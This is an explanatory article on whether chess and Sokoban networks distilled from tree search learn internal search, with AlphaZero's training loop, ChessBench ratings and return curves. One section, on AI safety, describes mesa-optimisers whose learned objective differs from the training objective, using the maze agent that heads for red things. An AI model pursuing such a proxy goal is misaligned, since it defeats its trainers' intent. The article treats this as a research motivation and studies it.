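# Search distilled into neural networks, and what flat returns to inference compute show about it

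## What are search, distillation and returns to inference compute?

Board game programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search. They generate possible continuations, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and play the most promising move. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on the results of such searches, and some of these networks play chess well without a search program. It is often unclear whether such a network has only stored the results or has also learned to search while it computes a move. One proposed test is to give the network more computation and see whether it plays better.

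*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a chess puzzle. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

A tree search solves this by working through thousands of continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, and the conventional engine Stockfish about 70 million. Jenner and colleagues instead ran the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, without the engine's tree search. The network produced the knight move in one run. We cannot tell from the move alone whether the network compared continuations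 internally or matched the position to patterns learned in training.

### Search, plan and look-ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a study of a network that solves a box-pushing puzzle, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish planning from search, terms that writers often use interchangeably. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a way of reaching a decision by generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The plans can be partial, and a network may judge them by rough heuristics without working out the exact state each one leads to, but it must represent competing plans and select among them.

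A system can therefore have a plan without having searched for it, like a delivery driver with a printed route. Taufeeque and colleagues set two conditions for saying that a network has a plan of its own. A simple model must be able to predict the network's future actions from its internal state, and changing that state must change the actions to match.

Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the player compares several lines. In the three-ply puzzle (a ply is a single move by one player), a player who puts the knight on g6 after working out that the rook will then give mate on h4 has looked ahead along one line. A player that searches also generates a line beginning with some other move, judges where it leads, and prefers the knight move because its line is worth more. If the mating line is worth 1 and the rival line 0.3, the player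 searches by working out both values and choosing the larger. A player that considers only the mating line looks ahead without searching, but makes the same move. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line and state that they did not test whether Leela's network compares lines.

Search can also take place inside or outside a network. In external search, a program such as a tree search calls the network many times and combines its answers. In internal search, the network does the generating, evaluating and choosing in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and no outside program calls it. Papers on language models sometimes draw the line between internal and external differently. *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a study of language models given extra computation, counts drawing several answers and keeping the best as "internal", because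 all the information comes from the model and its prompt. By the definition above, a program that does this is searching externally.

### Networks, distillation and inference compute

A policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each move, and a value network estimates the result from that position. AlphaZero combines the two in one network, which Silver and colleagues write as (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where *s* is the position and θ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The vector **p** holds the move probabilities, and *v* is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

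Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, give an example of such an output. In one position, Leela's network assigned 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7, 28.8% to a queen capture on h7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7, although the capture on h7 was checkmate. These figures do not show that the network compared three lines, because even a policy network that only matches patterns gives a number to every legal move.

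A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In the version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each pass goes through all 15 layers once, so an easy position receives as much computation as a hard one. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so it can continue a computation across steps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built a recurrent network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its best version applies three layers three times at every time step, giving it nine layers of sequential computation before each action. An experimenter can also give it thinking steps, in which it updates its state without acting.

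Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled the chess engine Stockfish 16. They used it to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion scores and would take about 8,864 days of engine time without parallel processing. They then trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict the scores. The networks still chose good moves in positions absent from the training data, which nearly every new game reaches, so Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation as the explanation. Their result does not show what the networks compute instead.

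The label "without search" needs some qualification for their main player. Its network scores one move at a time, so the player runs it once for each legal move, around 30 times in a typical position, and outside code picks the highest score. Strictly speaking, this is an external comparison one ply deep. Leela's policy network scores all the moves in one pass, so it is a cleaner test case.

Inference compute is the computation a trained system uses when it runs, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Distillation moves computation from use to training. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this amortised optimisation. Collecting solutions and learning from them takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes only a forward pass. A direct optimiser, such as a tree search, works out each answer afresh for the current situation. Training compute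 and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found a simple trade-off between them for AlphaZero-style programs playing the board game Hex. It suggests this is because computation at run time has to deal with only one position, while training has to serve the whole range of positions.

### Evidence from inside and from outside

Researchers with access to a network's activations have two main methods for studying it. One is to train a probe, a small model that reads a specified piece of information, such as a future move, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

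Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in part of its activations. The experimenter runs the network on one position and replaces that part with the corresponding activations from a slightly altered position. If the output changes sharply, it depended on information in the replaced part.

A return curve plots a system's performance against a compute setting, which is any quantity an experimenter can raise to spend more inference compute, such as simulations in a tree search, thinking steps or extra tokens. The weights stay fixed, and plotting the curve requires no access to the system's internals. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) includes an example for Hex, with performance measured in Elo, a rating computed from game results. The tree search used 64 nodes throughout training and only the number of nodes at test time varied, so every change in Elo came from search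 at test time. Silver and colleagues plotted a similar curve for chess, with thinking time per move as the setting, and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did.

Let *P*(*c*) be performance at compute setting *c*. The return from raising the setting from *c*₁ to *c*₂ is *P*(*c*₂) − *P*(*c*₁), and it is flat if there is no measurable gain. Whether a return is flat depends on the setting, the range and the measure of performance. The measure alone can matter because, as Silver and colleagues point out, the many draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale.

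A lookup table that lists one move for every position returns the same move each time it is consulted, so its performance curve *P*(*c*) is flat, at a height that depends on the quality of the entries. A tree search that stops after a fixed amount of work *W*, however much time the user allows, has a curve that can rise while compute *c* is below *W* but is flat above it, with *P*(*c*) = *P*(*W*). An experimenter whose lowest compute setting already exceeds *W* will therefore record a flat line for both the search and the table.

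The knight puzzle is a small example. When a tree search that counts pieces and recognises checkmate looks two plies ahead, the knight move appears to lose the knight. At three plies the search finds the mate, and a fourth or fifth ply cannot improve on it. An experiment that starts at three plies would therefore show a flat return to extra compute, even though the program searches every time.

Poor selection can have the same effect. Generating more candidates helps only if something can identify a good one, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes for repeated sampling from language models. In the control system audited in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026), the usable selection rule did worse than choosing at random. A more basic difficulty is that one-pass networks have no compute setting of their own. Running Leela's policy network again on the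 same position gives the same probabilities.

### Why internal search matters

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety, where many people worry about models that can make deliberate, multi-step plans (Filan, 2024, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this worry its standard form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. An agent that searches for ways to reach its own goal is an optimiser under this definition, but a tool such as a bottle cap is not, because a human designer did the searching for a way to keep water in the bottle.

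Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that meets this definition a mesa-optimiser. They warn that its objective may differ from the one used in training. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and the difference shows only when it enters a maze with blue doors. There, an agent that learned to reach red things could navigate competently to the wrong place.

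They also offered a reason to expect internal search in games, using a toy model. Suppose training can supply *B* bits of optimisation, and the task contains *N* situations that each need a different policy. Training can spend everything on tuning responses, or it can spend *f*(*x*) on producing a network that contributes *x* bits of search in whatever situation arises. Each situation then receives

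(*B* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

As *N* grows, the tuning is spread more thinly, but search contributes as much as before. Because chess has an enormous variety of positions, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that, under reasonable limits on computation, an ordinary network trained to play it well would have to learn something like a tree search. They acknowledged that their theoretical model makes many questionable simplifications. The conjecture about chess can be tested on strong chess networks that choose moves in a single forward pass.

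The answer could affect how well users can predict a system's future behaviour from its past behaviour. Conjecture argues that a direct optimiser with enough compute can act arbitrarily differently from how it acted before, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its training generalises. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, accordingly introduced the Sokoban work as an empirical test of mesa-optimisers. Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso later presented the network as a "model organism" for them.

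*searching for searching for search* sets out a further hope, that finding the search inside a network would reveal the goal behind it, but concludes that the project may be too conceptually fraught to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but wrote in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

A behavioural test would still be attractive, because examining a network's internals takes a great deal of preparation. Jenner and colleagues needed only about a day of computing on a fast graphics processor for all their experiments. But they first had to narrow 900,000 puzzles down to 22,500 suitable ones and devise altered positions that would mislead a strong network without affecting a weak one. They also knew where to look, because the architecture gives each square of the board its own place in the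 network. Measuring a return curve requires none of this, and outsiders can do it even when a developer keeps the weights secret.

Whether flat returns to inference compute are evidence against search or planning depends partly on how those terms are defined. Guez and colleagues treated planning as a property of behaviour, and counted good use of extra thinking time as one sign of it. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly. On their approach, a flat return counts directly against planning. Hubinger and colleagues define search by the algorithm a system runs, regardless of its inputs and outputs. On that definition, a flat return is evidence against internal search only if there is good reason to think a searching network would have gained from the extra compute.

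## How is search trained into a network's weights?

Leela Chess Zero's network learned to choose moves by imitating tree searches guided by earlier versions of itself. The method comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which searches a position with help from its current network, records how often the search tried each move, and trains the network to predict those frequencies. The next search starts from the better predictions, and the cycle repeats throughout training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how AlphaZero's predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, also learned from its own searches.

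### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of its training games. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an external search that grows a tree of positions over many simulations. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides a simulation into four phases:

- Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree it has built so far.
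- Expansion: when it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
- Evaluation: it runs the network on the new position to estimate the result and to get a probability for each move there.
- Backup: it carries the estimated result back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it.

During selection, the program uses a rule known as PUCT, which Rosin introduced in 2011 and Silver's team later refined, according to *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). In position *s*, the program takes the move *a* with the highest score

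*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ<sub>b</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*P*(*s*, *a*), the prior, is the probability the policy network gives the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has taken that move from *s*, and Σ<sub>b</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*) is the total for all moves from *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. The constant *c* sets the weight of the prior relative to *Q*.

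A move with a high prior and few visits has a large second term, so the search tries it early. Each visit shrinks that term, so the search keeps returning to the move only if its *Q* is good. Silver and colleagues point out that because *Q* is an average, errors in the network's estimates of single positions tend to cancel out. Given enough simulations, searches of this type converge in two-player games to the minimax value, which is the result when both sides play their best moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) states this for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

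Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and let *c* = 1. After 400 visits, the search has tried A 280 times, B 80 times and C 40 times. The second terms in the formula are about 0.03, 0.10 and 0.10, so the three scores are equal if A's average value is about 0.07 higher than B's and C's. This is a small lead on a scale from −1 to +1, but it is enough for A to get 70% of the visits.

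AlphaZero turns the visit counts into a list of shares, **π** = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and in training games it picks its move at random with these probabilities. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, the position where it has to move, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network would neglect. When the game ends, the program records the result *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then comes with two targets, the visit shares and the result. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

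*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> ln *p*<sub>a</sub> + *k*‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result *v*. The last is a small penalty on large weights. The middle term, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the network's move probabilities **p** predict the search's visit shares. In the example, the network's probabilities are still the priors 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the cross-entropy is

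−(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.99 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the network matched the shares exactly, the cross-entropy would fall to about 0.80. It cannot reach zero, because the target itself is spread over three moves. The training step raises A's probability and lowers those of B and C, with a push proportional to the difference between target and output: +0.3 for A, −0.2 for B and −0.1 for C.

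For chess, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network for 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions, while AlphaZero played 44 million games. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Most of the chips were therefore used to produce the search results that the network learned to imitate.

Leela's policy network has the same kind of target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the network as trained with a cross-entropy loss against the root visit counts, scaled to add up to one. A network trained this way learns to spread its probability over several moves where the search spread its visits.

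### Expert iteration

AlphaZero is an example of expert iteration, a more general scheme that Anthony, Tian and Barber developed independently of AlphaGo Zero in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Expert iteration pairs a slow expert, usually a tree search, with a fast apprentice, usually a neural network. The expert finds good moves in a sample of positions, and the apprentice learns to predict those moves. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches, and the cycle repeats. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls the search a policy improvement operator, meaning that it takes in a policy and returns a better one.

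Anthony and colleagues tested the two halves of the cycle separately on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate an ordinary MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned the visit shares. Both failed to predict the search's chosen move in about 47% of positions, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so a network that learns from them can trade accuracy in positions where a mistake matters little for accuracy where it matters more.

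After further training, the stronger network won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. That is too close to half to show that the network was better, but it matched the search without doing any search of its own. The search was a fairly weak teacher, since it relied on random playouts, which are a crude way to judge a position.

In the second half of the cycle, Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, and the new search won 97% of its games against the old one. The network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the number of simulations in the old search raised its win rate to only 56%. Later in training, apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds.

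### The fixed point

Suppose the network in the three-move example learns its target perfectly, so it outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the program searches the position again, A will get an even larger share of the visits, because A now has the highest prior as well. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) provides the mathematics for working out where this process stops.

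They showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution of an optimisation problem. Let *q*<sub>a</sub> be the value the search finds for move *a*, π<sub>θ</sub> the network's policy, *N* the total number of visits and |*A*| the number of legal moves. Among all ways **y** of dividing probability between the moves, the search approximates the one that maximises

Σ<sub>a</sub> *q*<sub>a</sub>*y*<sub>a</sub> − λ KL(π<sub>θ</sub>, **y**), with λ = *c*√*N* / (|*A*| + *N*).

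The first part favours moves with high values. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The solution is

*y*<sub>a</sub> = λ π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) / (α − *q*<sub>a</sub>),

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. A higher value *q*<sub>a</sub> makes the denominator smaller, so a better move receives a larger share relative to its prior.

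In the example, λ is about 0.05, and the formula turns the priors 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 into the shares 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the values stay the same and the network matches every target, the next two searches raise A's share to about 0.87 and then 0.94. A longer search raises A's share faster, because λ shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, giving the network's policy less weight. With 10,000 visits instead of 400, the same lead in value would give A a share of 0.92 after the first search.

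The process stops when the target equals the policy, *y*<sub>a</sub> = π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*). By the formula, α − *q*<sub>a</sub> then equals λ for every move the policy plays with nonzero probability, so all those moves have the same search value. If one move is better than the rest, the policy has to concentrate on a single move.

But that single move could be the wrong one. A move with a prior of zero gets a share of zero however good it is, so a policy that always plays an inferior move can also satisfy the equation. Grill and colleagues assume that every prior is above zero, and the noise that AlphaZero adds at the root helps keep neglected moves under consideration.

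At the fixed point, training on the search's output leaves the policy unchanged. This holds only for that particular search. A longer search, or one with a better value network, might show that one of two seemingly equal moves is better, and training could then continue. Adding the original search at run time would not change the network's move probabilities, because they already match the search's output, so an experimenter would record a flat return. This would be true whether the network produced those probabilities by recalling patterns or by searching internally.

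### Why networks fall short of it

In practice, the trained network usually still performs worse alone than with search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a stark gap between the two for AlphaGo Zero. Part of the reason is capacity, since a single pass has to match a search that runs the network hundreds of times on the same position. The target also moves, since each improvement in the network strengthens the search it is trained to match.

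The targets are also noisy. Visit counts are whole numbers, so a search with five simulations can only give shares in steps of 0.2, and a move it never tries gets no improved estimate. Grill and colleagues measured the effect in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, using a scaled-down version of MuZero. MuZero searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that MuZero also trains its policy to predict the search's choices.

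Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution of their equation as the training target. This change brought most of the improvement they found with five simulations per move, but made no noticeable difference with 50. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in chess, where a typical position has about 30 legal moves. This is closer to the 50-simulation case, so rounding in the visit counts is probably a minor source of error there.

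In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) describe a deeper difficulty with using the network alone. Imitating a search differs in two respects from playing well without one.

The moves a search recommends may not be the best training targets for a network that will play without search. A search recommends moves for a player who will search again on the next turn. It can safely recommend a sacrifice that wins only if four exact moves follow, because that player can search for each one. A network that chooses each move in a single pass may miss one and lose, so a quieter move could give it better results, even if the search rates that move lower.

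The second is the choice of positions. AlphaZero's training games come from a player that searches before every move. A network playing without search makes mistakes that this player would avoid, which lead to positions that are rare in its training data. A learner driver who had only watched an expert would have a similar problem after drifting out of the lane.

Anthony and colleagues took a precaution against this in Hex. After the first 100,000 positions, they let the apprentice network play, picked 300,000 more positions from its games, and used the search to label them. The network gained 120 Elo, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the choice of positions, because the network also had four times as much data. Miłosz and colleagues addressed the problem more directly, by fine-tuning Leela's network on games it played without search.

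### Training without the loop

Supervised learning can also train a network on a search that never changes. Ruoss and colleagues did this with ChessBench, a dataset they made with Stockfish. The network could not improve Stockfish's scores and never trained on positions from its own play. One advantage is that Stockfish scores every legal move, including bad ones that MCTS would hardly visit.

In reinforcement learning without a search teacher, the network plays, and training makes the moves that led to good results more likely. These results are a much weaker signal than a search teacher provides. Suppose again that A is better than B by 0.07 and that every game ends in +1 or −1. A program would have to play about 400 games with each move to reduce the random error in the measured difference to 0.07. Training can pool evidence across similar positions, but the network still has to learn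 good moves from the results of whole games. It must also keep trying a move to learn anything about it. Miłosz and colleagues note that once a move's probability reaches zero, this kind of training cannot restore it.

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm of this type, starting both from the same Hex network. Over five training runs each, expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger networks. The comparison covers one game on a small board, but the result fits the explanation that search makes good moves easier to find.

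Guez and colleagues trained their Sokoban network by reinforcement learning, without giving it any search to imitate. If it plans, it must have learned to do so from rewards alone.

### What the loss leaves open

The network in AlphaZero's loop is trained on only a small summary of each search. Anthony and colleagues note that the result of a search fits into well under a kilobyte. It records the share of the search's visits that went to each move at the root, but omits the lines and replies the search examined and the values it compared. The network therefore has to learn its own way of computing the visit shares from the position.

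The policy loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs. A network that recognises patterns and one that searches internally therefore have the same cross-entropy if they give the same probabilities in every training position. The penalty *k*‖θ‖² depends on the size of the weights, not on the procedure they carry out.

Training could still favour one procedure indirectly. If calculating a few moves ahead lets a network of limited size fit more positions than storing patterns would, gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights, may produce a network that calculates. Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture about tree search in chess networks rests on a similar idea. But a network with few layers may be unable to do a long calculation, and stored patterns may be good enough for most positions.

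A network could also learn a mixture of search and heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the same training taught Leela's network both to look ahead and to prefer safe moves, and that this preference sometimes overrides the look-ahead.

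## How strong are these networks with the search switched off?

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo with its tree search and 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. The lower rating was still close to that of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

The Elo system turns a rating difference into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score about

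1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. AlphaGo Zero with search leads its own network by 2,130 points, so it should win practically every game between them. Researchers have found much smaller gaps in chess, although frequent draws probably explain part of the difference.

### ChessBench

The most detailed comparison for chess comes from Ruoss and colleagues. The games in their ChessBench dataset came from the website Lichess and contained about 530 million distinct positions. In each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted this into a chance of winning:

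win % = 100 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.00368 × centipawns</sup>).

An advantage of one pawn comes to 59%, and three pawns to 75%. The networks were trained to predict which of 128 equal bins on this scale a score falls into.

They compared three training targets, each of which leads to a different way of choosing a move:

- Action values: the network receives a position and a legal move, and predicts Stockfish's score for that move. The player takes the move with the highest score.
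- State values: the network receives only a position and predicts its score. The player runs it on the position after each legal move and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent.
- Behavioural cloning: the network receives a position and predicts Stockfish's best move, so the player needs only one pass.

In a trial with a network of 9 million weights and data from 1 million games, action values gave the best results. The network trained on them solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 77.5% for state values and 65.7% for behavioural cloning. Part of its advantage came from having more data, because a typical position provides about 30 action values but only one state value. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were equally strong, and both were about 250 Elo ahead of the behavioural clone.

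These 250 points may have two causes. The clone does not compare all the legal moves one ply ahead, and it also had less to learn from, since its target records only Stockfish's first choice. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training the clone on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

### The same networks with and without search

In their main experiment, they trained three action-value networks on the full dataset and entered them in a tournament with AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish. Each pair of players played 400 games. The puzzle column below shows how many of 10,000 Lichess puzzles each player solved, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct.

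| Player | Search outside the network | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | one ply | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | one ply | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
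| Transformer, 9 million weights | one ply | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | one ply | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | one ply | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | full search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | full search | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, the full programs should score about 98% and 96% against their own policy networks. Each program uses the same weights with and without search, so differences in training cannot explain these gaps. Both policy networks are evidently well short of the fixed point of their training, where a search of this kind would add almost nothing.

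The 270-million-weight transformer finished 412 points behind its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move. A stronger teacher might not have helped much. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to score each move, the 9-million-weight network trained on those scores solved 83.3% of puzzles instead of 84.0%. At that scale, the network's size or the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the quality of the scores.

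The one-ply comparison made by the transformers and the two value networks appears to help. AlphaZero's value network was 215 points stronger than its policy network, and Leela's was 126 points stronger. Leela's policy network made no such comparison but was about level with the largest transformer, at 2292 against 2299. It had learned from visit shares, so its strength fits the suggestion that a one-pass player benefits from a training target that covers several moves.

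Comparisons between programs are less reliable. For example, AlphaZero and Leela are given the history of the game, while the transformers are given little more than the current position.

Solving puzzles is also different from playing well. The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but its rating was 171 points lower. A puzzle presents a position with a decisive move to find. In a game, a player also has to handle quiet positions and avoid blunders for dozens of moves. Strong human players who studied the transformer's games found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

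In a more extreme case, Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned a Leela network on puzzle solutions alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost about 260 Elo.

### Chessformer

That Leela network is a Chessformer, the strongest published design for choosing chess moves in a single pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. It also learns which squares should influence one another in a given position. In one example, this part of the network links a rook to the squares a rook could reach.

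The version with 191 million weights learned from games that Leela had played against itself with search. In a tournament where the 270-million-weight transformer's rating was fixed at 2299, this version was rated 2374 when its policy network chose moves in one pass, and 2466 when its value network compared the legal moves. The one-pass player was thus 75 points ahead of the transformer, with a margin of error of about 37 points on each rating. It used about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with the transformer's 427 billion. An earlier version by Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, had already reached 2347 in one pass.

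Much of this progress came from fitting the architecture to the chessboard. In networks of about 4 million weights, Monroe and colleagues' way of representing the relations between squares added 83 Elo over a standard method and increased the computation by less than a tenth. So a rise in single-pass strength doesn't necessarily mean that a network has started to search, or that it searches further than before.

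The results look weaker when winning takes several moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 191-million-weight Chessformer on positions with a forced checkmate, and counted a position as solved only if the network kept the mate available at every turn:

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the drop in accuracy. If a correct first move in a mate in five leads to a typical mate in four, which the network solves 77.2% of the time, then it must be finding that first move only about 75% of the time to solve roughly 58% of mates in five. The accuracy figures fit two explanations for these failures. The network may look ahead internally and fail because the line is too long to work out in one pass, or it may recognise patterns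 and fail because long mates are more varied and each pattern is rarer in training.

### Is 2895 a grandmaster's rating?

The 270-million-weight transformer was rated 2895 in 174 fast games against humans on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues fixed its tournament rating at the Lichess rating against programs, so the tournament figure of 2299 does not independently confirm it.

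The same player can have both ratings because an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other players in its pool. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every expected score unchanged. Few humans on Lichess play against programs, so few games keep the two scales aligned.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the gap. Programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do. They also keep playing in lost positions, where humans tend to resign, and the transformer sometimes has trouble finishing a won game. Its training data scores every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so it doesn't learn to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It can switch from one winning plan to another without completing either.

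To reduce this problem, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. An external search therefore helped the player finish some of its won games.

Ratings can also change between tournaments that nominally use the same scale. Monroe and Chalmers took a rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy network from an earlier version of the ChessBench paper. The later version gives 1777, although the largest transformer is rated 2299 in both. Small rating differences between players from separate tournaments therefore mean little.

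Ruoss and colleagues call a rating of 2895 grandmaster level, but only against humans. Miłosz and colleagues think even this goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master". Online ratings are well above in-person ratings for players of the same strength. The only results they found against humans outside Lichess were from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. None of the networks had played at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments, which Miłosz and colleagues think would be needed to settle the question.

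### Do more layers help?

A network that searched internally would have to carry out the steps of its search one after another, and in a transformer these steps could take place in successive layers. Ruoss and colleagues therefore tested whether deeper networks play better. They trained networks with different numbers of layers but the same total number of weights, on data from 1 million games:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
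|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Each network was scored on 1,000 puzzles, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The differences between the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers could easily be due to chance. Oddly, the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that some training runs went better than others for reasons unrelated to depth.

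The plateau may mean that eight layers are enough for whatever procedure these networks learn from this amount of data. Alternatively, more depth may help, but narrower layers cancel the gain. With a fixed number of weights, a 32-layer network must have narrower layers than an 8-layer one, so each layer can represent less about the position.

The large transformers allow a rough check of whether extra layers help more than extra size alone. The 136-million-weight and 270-million-weight versions have the same width, but the first has 8 layers and the second has 16. Doubling the depth, which roughly doubled the number of weights, raised the rating by 40 points. Widening the 8-layer network from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, or about 60 points for each of nearly four doublings in size. Extra layers therefore helped no more than a general increase in size.

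Neither result rules out internal search. A network that examines a few short lines and finishes within eight layers would not benefit from another eight unless it were trained to search further. The big improvement between four and eight layers does not establish that the networks search, because recognising complex patterns can also take several layers. Each depth also required a separately trained network, so the table does not show how one network's strength changes with more inference compute.

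### Could the networks have memorised their moves?

The simplest way to play well without searching would be to memorize Stockfish's answers. Ruoss and colleagues checked how many of their test positions were also in the training data. The overlap was 14.7% for positions from ordinary games, mostly from the opening, and 1.33% for puzzles. Even if the largest transformer solved all the repeated puzzles from memory, it must have solved at least 95.3% of the rest without having seen them in training.

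This rules out a simple lookup table, but the check counts only exact matches. A position counts as new even if the only difference is that a pawn on the edge of the board stands one square further forward, though the best move is often the same. A network could do well on such positions by recognising that they resemble ones it has seen.

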